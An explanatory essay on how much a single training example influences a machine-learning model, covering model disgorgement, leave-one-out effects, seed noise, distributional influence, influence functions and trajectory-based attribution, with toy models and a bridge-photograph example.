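# The influence of a single training example on a model, and why its unique information is hard to define

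## What a model takes from its training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a computer sets by fitting them to a collection of examples. The *influence* of one example is the change in the model's behaviour caused by including it in the collection. Its *unique information* is the information it provides that the rest of the collection does not. Both notions start from a comparison with a model that nobody has built, one trained without that example, such as a single photograph.

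A model probably takes very little from most individual photographs in a large collection, but people have quite different reasons for wanting to know how much. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) sorts the troublesome data into four kinds: personal, proprietary, toxic and low-quality.

The FTC, the US regulator for consumer protection, brought a privacy case against Everalbum, the company behind a photo app called Ever. It alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The proposed settlement required the company to delete those pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. Deleting a whole model is a blunt remedy, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what any single picture contributed.

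People who raise copyright questions often want the model to be kept. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) describes an artist who wonders how a generated image would have looked without their portfolio, and a platform that needs to know which sources an output depended on to pay the contributors. Kearns, interviewed in *Model Disgorgement* (Scheffler, 2024), raises a looser complaint. A model trained on all of Andy Warhol's work can paint a skateboarding cat in his style, and the executor of Warhol's estate may object even though the model has copied no single picture.

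Toxic data raises the worry that the model's outputs will come to resemble it. Wrong labels are a more ordinary problem, but a dangerous one in medicine. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis prediction model trained on outcome labels that later proved wrong. The hospital may want to keep the patient's record and remove only the effect of the label, whereas a patient who withdraws consent wants the effect of the whole record removed. So "the contribution of this example" can mean the effect of the label or of the whole record, depending on who is asking.

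The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased. Kearns told Quach (2024), in *‘Disgorgement’: Amazon researchers suggest ways to get rid of bad AI data*, that the regulation had no rule for what should happen to a model that a company had already trained on the data. Two years later, Porter and colleagues still describe that point as legally untested.

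### How training works

The adjustable numbers in a model are its *weights*, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs the model on a handful of examples, called a batch, and compares each output with the answer that the example supplies: a label such as "bridge", or, for many image generators, the clean picture that the model should recover from a noisy copy. A single number, the *loss*, sums up how far off the outputs were. The computer then works out the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and moves every weight a short distance the other way. Then it takes the next batch. In symbols, one step is

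w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w_t),

where w_t stands for the weights after t steps, ℓ_i for the loss on example i, ∇ for the gradient, B for the number of examples in the batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The sum runs over the batch.

An example affects the model only through the gradients it adds to these sums. Each gradient depends on how earlier examples have already changed the weights, and the computer doesn't separately record how much each example changed them, so nobody can read one photograph's contribution from the finished model.

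A model with a single weight illustrates the process. Suppose three photographs have brightness scores of 2, 4 and 9, and the model predicts the same score, its weight w, for every photograph. The loss on each photograph is half the squared error, and every batch contains all three. The gradient of the average loss is then w − 5, because 5 is the mean score. From w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, and approaches a limit of 5. Without the brightest photograph, the same procedure would have approached 3, so including that photograph raises the limit by 2.

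The toy's loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start, but the loss of a deep network has many low places. Which one training reaches depends on the *seed*, meaning the fixed random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data will generally give two different models. The differences can matter to users. Stefano Soatto, who leads AI teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recalls in ENGenuity's *Alumnus Profile* that the second version of a document-reading service had a 30% lower error rate than the first, but some customers asked for the old one back. His team found that identical models, trained in the same way on the same data, could make equally many mistakes but mostly different ones.

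*Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) uses S = {z_1, …, z_n} for the training set, where z_i is one training example, such as an image x_i with its label y_i, and S_-i for the set without z_i. The *retrained model* is the model trained from scratch without the examples being studied, so for a single example z_i it is the model trained on S_-i.

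That definition doesn't say whether the two runs use the same random seed. If the seeds differ, the gap between the models mixes the effect of the example with the effect of chance. Murata and colleagues avoid this by fixing the seed. They repeat the procedure with the same random choices, so only what depends on the data changes, such as the contents of the batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example shifts the whole distribution. The two approaches can disagree about which example matters most, since a photograph may alter the outcome under one seed and hardly at all under another.

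An example's leave-one-out effect is the difference between a model trained with it and one trained without it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) treats this as the direct definition of a contribution, but calls it computationally prohibitive to measure for every example. A collection of a million photographs would need a million extra training runs. Testing every possible group is even less practical, since with only twenty contributors there are 1,048,575 different ways to leave out at least one of them.

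### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Influence concerns change. To say how much an example *told* the model, researchers borrow three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

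*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X is a fair coin and Y repeats its result nine times in ten, at random, then seeing Y removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about X.

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how different one probability distribution, p, is from another, q:

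KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence from the fair coin to the nine-in-ten coin is 0.74 bits. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so in the other direction it is 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, all three quantities are in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

These three measures describe random quantities, but a finished model is a fixed list of numbers. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore treat the weights as random, with the seed as one source of randomness, and write p(w | S) for the distribution of weights that training on S can produce. The unique information of z_i is then the mutual information between the weights and z_i, given all the other examples. This is hard to compute, so they bound it from above by the KL divergence between p(w | S) and p(w | S_-i), which they call the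 sample information. If that divergence is zero, the two distributions are the same, and nobody can tell from the weights whether z_i was in the training set.

So the vocabulary for one example exists. The trouble begins when people try to use it on real collections.

### The paper on model disgorgement

The 2024 paper that sorted troublesome data into four kinds states the problem in one sentence. It appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and has four authors. Alessandro Achille is a scientist at AWS who came to computer vision from pure mathematics. Soatto is a vice president at AWS and a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Michael Kearns is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon. The paper lists the fourth author, Carson Klingenberg, only under AWS. All four had ties to a company that sells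 AI models, which matters because much of the paper is about the trade-off between the cost of removing data and the quality of what remains.

The work goes back to 2019, when Achille, Soatto and the doctoral student Aditya Golatkar published a method for removing the effects of some training data from a deep network without retraining it, according to Amazon Science's profile of Achille, *I don't remember a time in my life when I wasn't interested*. The later paper covered much more. Soatto told Quach that mistakes will get into training data however careful the controls, so developers need a plan for when they are discovered. Kearns told Scheffler that the authors wrote for a broad audience and wanted to help people think about the trade-offs between methods.

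The paper uses *model disgorgement* to mean reducing or eliminating the effects of improperly used data on a model, by any method. Disgorgement is a legal term for giving up wrongful gains. The paper groups the methods by when the developer acts. Reactive methods are applied to a finished model. The developer either retrains it or alters its weights to imitate retraining, which many researchers call unlearning. Proactive methods prepare for later requests to remove data, for example by training separate submodels on separate portions of the data so that the developer can drop one of them. Preemptive methods limit how much any piece of data can affect the model, in the hope that later requests will need no action.

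Achille and colleagues say they will not attempt a formal definition of disgorgement, because the field has several approaches that are hard to compare. The lack of a definition shows in their account of preemptive methods. They write that these methods keep the influence of the "unique information" in any cohort of samples below a small value that the designer selects. They say difficulties remain with larger groups of data and with high-dimensional data such as images, "whose variability can almost entirely be ascribed to nuisance factors", such as lighting and viewpoint, that have no bearing on the task.

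That passage is important, but it is less precise than it seems. Harutyunyan and colleagues defined "unique information" for one example at a time, whereas the passage applies the term to a cohort of any size. It also conflates the two notions that this subject needs to keep separate. In an earlier version, *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), the methods bound the unique information itself, while in the published text they bound the influence of that information. The paper later discusses groups and how poorly differences in pixels match what people see, but it never mentions nuisance factors by name again.

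It is hard to define what information is unique to one photograph. Moving a camera half a step changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the scene the same. Almost every photograph is therefore unique in its pixels, but almost none of what makes it unique matters to the person training the model. If we compare photographs by what they show instead, thousands may hold much the same information, and it is unclear which one the model got it from.

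### The bridge photographs

Suppose a company trains an image generator on several million photographs, of which 1,006 show the same bridge. One person contributed a single picture, z_1, the only one that shows the bridge in fog. A second person uploaded a burst of five shots, z_2 to z_6, taken from the riverbank, where no other contributor had stood. They are nearly identical, apart from slight differences in a gull's position and a little camera shake. The remaining thousand, z_7 to z_1006, come from a thousand tourists, most of whom photographed the bridge from the same viewing platform on clear days.

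Which of these would the model miss?

The model might draw this bridge in fog well without z_1, even though no other picture in the collection shows that scene, because the collection may well include many other bridges in fog, as well as this bridge in sunshine. If the company deletes one shot of the burst, four near-copies remain and nothing seems lost, but deleting all five removes the view from the riverbank. Any one of the thousand tourists' pictures also seems dispensable, but if all of them were deleted, the model might be unable to draw the bridge at all, and the fog picture would be one of only six left that show it. Each tourist's picture also contains something that appears nowhere else in the collection, such as the face of a stranger at the railing, which has nothing to do with the bridge but may be the one part of the photograph that somebody wants removed.

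## Influence as the difference an example makes

To put a number on the leave-one-out effect of the fog picture, z_1, the company would choose a measurement of how a model behaves, apply it to the models trained with and without the picture, and subtract. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write this as

Inf(z_i) = m(w_S) − m(w_{S_-i}),

where w_S stands for the weights that come from training on S, w_{S_-i} for the weights of the retrained model, and m for the chosen measurement, such as the loss on one test image. When the measurement is a loss, many researchers subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means the example helped.

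The formula has a definite value only after someone decides what to measure, which other data both runs include, whether both runs use the same seed, and whether to delete the example or replace it with another.

### Four choices behind one subtraction

In the toy model with a single weight, the same training photograph can help or harm, depending on which new photograph we use to measure the loss. Training on photographs with brightness scores of 2, 4 and 9 gave the model a weight of 5, and training without the 9 gave 3. For a new photograph that scores 3, including the 9 raises the loss from 0 to 2. For one that scores 8, including it lowers the loss from 12.5 to 4.5.

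An example's influence also depends on the other data. Adding a second photograph that scores 9 raises the weight to 6. Deleting one of the pair then lowers it to 5, a change of 1 instead of 2. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found the same effect in a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which they trained further on questions and answers. A record's self-influence, meaning its influence on the model's loss for that same record, averaged 1.410 for records with no close copy in the data and 0.495 for records with four near-duplicates.

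Replacing an example gives a different answer from deleting it. If we swap the brightest photograph for one that scores 6, the toy model's weight falls only to 4. Deletion makes the training set smaller, while replacement keeps its size but adds the substitute's own effect. Researchers use both. Work on differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one example can change the trained models, compares datasets that are identical except for one example "held-out or replaced", as Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For the hospital with the wrong sepsis label, the natural choice is to replace the record with a correctly labeled copy.

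Once an example is removed, two runs with the same seed may differ in much more than that example. If the seed's random draws shuffle a list that is one item shorter, many of the remaining examples may land in different batches. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, avoided this by leaving the example in the list and multiplying its loss by zero. *LoRIF* (2026) describes another careful design, in which the researchers chose 50 of 1,024 text passages to remove, one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, once on all the passages and then once without each of the 50. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights, the same order of passages and the same division into batches, so a missing passage left a gap in its own batch and didn't change the others. Testing 50 passages this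 way took 2,550 training runs.

### Averaging over random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to measure the influence of every example at once with less computation. They worked with image classifiers and started from the leave-one-out version, in which the influence of z_i on a test image is the probability that a model trained on S labels the image correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained on S_-i. The probabilities are over the random choices in training. Estimating one of them with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs, and each left-out example needs its own runs. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is five million runs.

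So they trained each model on a random subset of the data instead. Every model then counts as a "with" model for the examples in its subset and as a "without" model for all the rest, and the same collection of models serves for every example. In the form that Meeus and colleagues use, with the loss ℓ as the measurement, the influence of z_i on a target z is

I(z_i → z) = E[ℓ(z) | z_i not in the subset] − E[ℓ(z) | z_i in the subset],

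where E stands for the average over random subsets and seeds. Feldman and Zhang used subsets of 70% of the data, with 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 models for each of two smaller collections. Their error bound works out at about 0.05 for the 2,000 models and 0.035 for the 4,000, on a scale where influence runs from −1 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to language models. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They then measured the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model predicted correctly. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of their records.

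The method saves a lot of computing, but it no longer measures the effect of removing one example from the full collection. If we train the toy model on random pairs of its three photographs, the weight averages 6 when the pair includes the brightest one and is 3 when it doesn't. The influence is therefore 3, whereas leave-one-out gave 2. The difference arises because smaller subsets contain fewer other examples to make up for the missing one.

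The burst of five shots from the riverbank shows how far this can go. When the company deletes one shot from the full collection, the other four always remain. In a random half of the collection, all four are missing about one time in 16, and in a random quarter nearly one time in three. The same shot will therefore tend to look more influential in an experiment with quarters than in one with halves. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise, because larger subsets come closer to the leave-one-out effect but leave fewer models without any given example. (With halves, the result is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit among contributors.)

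### When the seed matters more than the example

Averaging over many models also reduces the randomness of training, which can easily outweigh the effect of one example. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of seeds whose networks differed by more than 1% in accuracy on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. These differences had almost no correlation with differences on fresh images, so the network with the higher score was not really better. As with the models that Soatto's team compared, the networks differ mostly in which images they get wrong. This makes influence harder to study, because researchers usually want to know about particular images.

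In 2023 Nguyen and colleagues tested how often the effect of removing one example can be distinguished from this noise. They used very small training sets, 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, so that they could test every pairing of a training image with a test image. For each training image, they trained small networks from ten random starts with the image and ten without it, and kept five versions of each network from late in training. A statistical test gave each pairing a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect. Researchers usually look for values below 0.05.

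The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the pictures. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if no image had any influence, so the test detected no influence for a typical pair of pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the starting weights and varied only the batches, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, which suggests that the starting weights caused more of the noise than the batches did. They found a few pairs in which the influence was steady across seeds, and recommended trusting attributions only for pairs like those. One image in 150 should matter far more than one in several million, so influence is probably even harder to detect in a large collection.

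The noise is worse for some models than for others. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of the training data. They measured the variance of a model's output between seeds on the same subset, and the variance of its average output between subsets. The median ratio of the first variance to the second was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but only 0.39 and 0.19 for two language models.

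This noise also makes predictions of influence hard to judge. If λ is the ratio and the researchers average R seeds for each subset, the correlation between predicted and measured outputs shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). With λ = 3.43, a perfect prediction would correlate at only 0.48 with single retrainings and at 0.77 with averages of five. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least twice on each subset, estimating the noise from how much the runs disagree, and subtracting it. They can then reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. But the corrected score is pooled over many large removals and doesn't measure the effect of a single photograph.

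Suppose that removing one photograph shifts the average loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds. To estimate that shift with a standard error half its size, the company would need 80,000 independent runs with the photograph and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". In their view, a formula that fails to predict the result of one retraining may still be good, because no formula could have predicted that result.

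### Comparing distributions of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues stop treating the randomness as a nuisance and compare whole distributions of outcomes. Let P be the distribution of the measurement over seeds when training includes z_i, and Q the distribution when it doesn't. They define *distributional influence* as

DistInf(z_i) = Δ(P, Q),

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. Taking the difference between the means gives ordinary influence, averaged over seeds. The difference between the variances shows whether the example makes runs agree more or less with each other. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the outcomes in P to turn them into those in Q. The sample information from the previous section makes a similar comparison, using the KL divergence and the weights themselves instead of a measurement.

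The choice of Δ can change which example counts as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve through a set of points and examined the predictions for one new input. Removing the point x_30 moved the average prediction most. Removing x_31 moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. A comparison of averages alone would overlook x_31, even though including it made a single run more reliable. The researchers also found images of handwritten digits whose removal made runs agree more but barely changed the average.

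*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of why averages aren't enough. Suppose removing example d_1 always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing d_2 raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain only once should remove d_1, because removing d_2 will probably achieve nothing, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove d_2.

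Their answer is to define influence by how well a statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. Imagine an analyst who sees the measurement from one run and has to guess whether the training set included the example. The analyst can raise a false alarm, by declaring the example missing when it was there, or can miss a real removal. For each rate of false alarms, α, there is a lowest possible rate of misses, β, and the curve that links the two is the example's *f-influence*. An example that makes no difference leaves the analyst guessing, so β = 1 − α. If P and Q are bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart, the single number μ describes the whole curve:

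μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With 5% false alarms, the analyst misses 74% of removals when μ is 1, and 9% when μ is 3. Privacy auditors set themselves much the same puzzle when they try to guess whether a model's training data included a certain record.

Panda and colleagues argue that μ is enough in practice. Training consists of many similar small steps, and they prove that the curve for such a process approaches the bell-shaped case, much as the sum of many random quantities does. This lets them rank all examples by one number. But their own example fits this approach poorly, because an effect that appears in one run out of ten doesn't look like a shifted bell curve. A single score also discards the distinction between d_1 and d_2 that they began with.

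Another difficulty is that an easily detected effect isn't necessarily important. If nothing else varied between runs, the analyst could detect the removal of d_1 every time but the removal of d_2 only one time in ten. The test would therefore rank d_1 far above d_2, even if d_1's gain of 0.1% hardly mattered.

### Asking about this particular model

Distributional influence and f-influence describe a training procedure: what tends to happen when somebody trains in a certain way on certain data. But the company's customers use one model, which came from one run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on estimating influence without retraining, start from the error that any prediction about a retrained model must make. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

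average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between seeds.

A better method can shrink the first part, but the second comes from the random choices in training, so no knowledge of the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the seed and ask how a specific model would have turned out with different data. This makes the second part zero and gives the question one exact answer. They point out that the exact answers for many models could be averaged to describe the training procedure, but the answer for one model cannot be recovered from that average.

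An example's effect in a single training run can depend on when it comes up. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines the effect of removing an example from one step of a particular run, and notes that two identical examples can have different effects if they come up at different stages. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) took four stretches of the training of a language model with 152 million weights and, for each stretch, retrained the model 48 times with a different 1% of the text blocks missing. The typical change in the loss on held-out text was 0.08% of the remaining loss in the first stretch and about 1.1% by the third. The absolute changes were tiny because the loss had fallen by a factor of about 600. The smallest typical change was 0.000006, about six times the precision of the arithmetic. The effect of removing a single block would presumably have been even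 harder to detect.

An exact answer about one run may also reveal little about the example itself. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training an image classifier twice with every random choice fixed, but with a single weight changed before the second run by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The classifier's accuracy went from 90.0% to 90.12%, and its loss on the test images from 0.352 to 0.343. If changing one bit can do that, so can removing almost any photograph. The removal would be a real cause of the difference, but any other trivial disturbance would also cause one, and the photograph's content may have nothing to do with it.

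Which kind of answer someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A company deciding which pictures to license for its next generator should ask about the training procedure, since it hasn't trained the model yet. A patient who withdraws consent probably needs an answer about the procedure too, because any model that could have come from training without their record should satisfy them, whatever its seed. An artist who wonders how a certain image would have looked without their portfolio is asking about the model that made it, as is anyone else who wants to know what an example did to a deployed model. They should start with the single-model answer, then compare it with the changes that come from altering one bit or choosing another seed. If removing the portfolio changes the image no more than those do, there is little reason to attribute any of the image to the artist.

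### When an example changes which data come later

All these definitions assume that the training set exists before training begins, but some systems collect data as they learn. A program may choose between two options, receive a reward, adjust its preferences and choose again. Some methods for refining language models also train on what the model has just produced. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that one experience in such a system changes both the weights and, through them, which experiences follow.

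We can measure the influence of the first round in two ways, both of which start by cancelling what the program learned from it. We can train the altered program on the rest of the record exactly as it happened, which Rege calls replay, or let it make its own choices from the second round on and collect new data. The two methods give the same result with a fixed training set, but here they can differ even in sign. Imagine that the program tries the worse option first and gets no reward. Under replay, the program seems to end up better without learning from that round. But what it learned steered it towards the better option in the next round, so an altered program that makes its own choices explores less well and ends up worse.

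Rege shows that the full effect is the average replay effect plus a correction:

full effect = average replay effect + Σ_c (change in the probability of c) × (final performance after c),

where c runs over every possible course of later events, and all the effects are rates of change for a slight reweighting of the first round. The records of past events don't in general contain enough information to work out the correction. Even somebody who knew how the program would respond to every conceivable record would still not know how the surroundings would respond to a different program. Rege finds that the gap can be recovered if the program influences later events only through its own choices and the rule behind those choices is known. The gap also becomes small when the learning rate is low and the program keeps a fair chance of trying either option.

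An image generator can end up in the same position. Suppose the company trains its next version partly on pictures that users made with the current one and liked. The fog picture, z_1, may have helped produce hundreds of popular images of the bridge in fog. If the company then deletes z_1 and retrains on everything else, those images are still in the collection, although some would not exist without z_1.

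## Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large model once for every training example would take too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the leave-one-out effect from the model they already have. Their main tool is the *influence function*, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affected a fitted model. One early study had 24 observations and a model with ten parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute the formula for much larger models, and much of the later work extends this method or disputes its accuracy.

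### Deriving the influence function

Removing an example is all or nothing, while calculus deals with gradual changes. The derivation therefore gives z_i an adjustable emphasis, ε, and asks how the trained weights respond to it:

w(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/n) Σ_j ℓ_j(w) + ε ℓ_i(w),

where n is the number of training examples. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training. Setting it to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average loss, which removes it.

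At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σ_j ∇ℓ_j(w(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_i(w(ε)) = 0.

This must stay true as ε changes. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dw/dε) + ∇ℓ_i(w_S) = 0, and so dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w_S).

Here H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. To get from the weights to a prediction, we multiply by the gradient of the loss on a test example, and then by −1/n for the removal:

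change in test loss when z_i is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ_test(w_S)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w_S).

A positive result means that removal raises the loss, so the example was helping.

The training gradient, ∇ℓ_i, measures how sensitive the example's loss is to changes in the trained weights. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points, since the weights move further in directions that hardly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The test gradient measures how much this change affects the prediction in question.

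In the toy model with photographs of brightness 2, 4 and 9, the Hessian is 1 and the trained weight is 5. The gradient for the brightest photograph is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing it lowers the weight by 4/3, to about 3.67. The true weight after removal is 3. The formula is inaccurate here because it treats removing a third of the data as a small change. For a photograph four units above the mean, it gives a shift of 4/n, while the true shift is 4/(n − 1). With a million photographs the two would be almost identical. The prediction for a new photograph of brightness 3 is worse. Its loss is 2, and the formula predicts that the loss falls by 2.67, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative.

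For a model with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇ℓ_test with an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as computing a gradient. They do this once for each test example, then score every training example by taking the dot product of the result with that training example's gradient.

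### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the removal is small enough for a straight-line approximation. Logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers, meets the first two conditions if training includes a penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

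Deep networks usually break the first two assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and it is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined. The small-change assumption is safer when the example is one photograph among millions, but it can fail where the loss curves sharply.

The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature for the common losses. Koh and Liang used damping on an image network that had 2,616 weights and had not finished training. Their predictions for its 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes. They measured each change by continuing to train the same network without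 the image, rather than retraining from scratch.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tried a wider range of networks and got much less encouraging results. They compared predicted and measured influences by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the examples in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They started with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

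The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured influences were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, so extra training alone could have a larger effect than removing one image. They also found that, in a small digit classifier, the formula did well for the most influential training images and much worse for images with low scores. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

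### A different question from leave-one-out

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five causes. Two are approximation errors, one from the linear approximation and one from the approximate inversion of the curvature. The other three arise because the formula and retraining measure different things. The formula describes small changes around the trained weights, whereas retraining starts over and may reach very different weights. Damping keeps the weights near their trained values, which retraining doesn't do. And if the network had not finished learning, much of the change seen after training it further without the example comes from the extra training, not the example's removal. In every task that Bae and colleagues tried, these three differences accounted for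 most of the mismatch.

They then wrote down the question that the practical formula does answer. Its solution, the *proximal Bregman response function*, is the set of weights w that minimises

(1/n) Σ_j D_j(w, w_S) − (1/n) ℓ_i(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w_S‖²,

where D_j measures how far the prediction on training example z_j has moved from the finished model's prediction. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z_i, and the last one penalises changes to the weights. In words: if we push the finished model to do worse on this example, but keep its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were, how does it change?

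The formula estimates influence well under this new definition. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits. For a simple network, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes under the new definition, but −0.55 with the changes after retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.09. The estimated ranking of the examples was sometimes less accurate, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for one of the five networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets the estimates the same way and applies them to large language models.

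Bae and colleagues argue that the new question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding wrong labels. That seems right, since a wrongly labelled example should stand out when we push the model away from fitting it. But a patient who withdraws consent needs an answer to the original question. The new one starts from a model trained on the patient's record and is designed to preserve almost everything else the model learned, including whatever it learned with the record's help.

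### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, estimates the leave-one-out effect for one model trained with a fixed seed. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through every step, without assuming that training ended at a minimum.

Each example's loss has a multiplier, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The computer trains the model as usual, then works backwards through the training steps. It first calculates how the chosen measurement would respond to a slight change in the final weights. It uses this to calculate how each example in the last batch affected the measurement through those weights. It then calculates how the measurement would respond to a slight change in the weights just before that step, and repeats the process until it reaches the first step. An example's influence is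 the sum of its effects from all the steps in which it appeared.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse this family of methods, which follow the path, or trajectory, of the weights through training. For plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the effect of removing z_i from step s alone is roughly

(η/B) ∇ℓ_test(w_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1}) ∇ℓ_i(w_s),

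where T is the total number of steps, H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The two gradients play the same roles as before, but a chain of brackets has replaced the inverse Hessian. Each bracket describes what one later step does to the small shift that the example caused.

In the toy model, with a learning rate of 0.5, every later step halves the shift. Over a long run, the contributions add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, which is the inverse Hessian, so the two methods agree. In a deep network, some brackets enlarge the shift instead, and the methods can give different results.

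The backward pass needs the weights from every step, but a large model's weights take up too much space to save thousands of times. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* by saving only a few snapshots and rerunning the training between them to recover the rest. The rerun must reproduce the original exactly, so the company training the model would need to record every random choice.

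This gives an exact derivative, but a derivative describes the effect of a slight change in the multiplier, while removing the example changes it from 1 to 0. The prediction works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that doubling the change in an example's multiplier roughly doubles the effect. Standard training often isn't smooth, and when Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through ordinary routines, they often got infinite values, and the results were generally useless for improving the training. To measure smoothness, they train three times, shifting the multipliers by the same small amount between runs, and compare the two resulting changes. They then alter the training routine to make it smoother. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but this ignores the influence of the data used in those steps. Neither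 remedy helps much with a deployed model that a company has already trained with a routine that isn't smooth.

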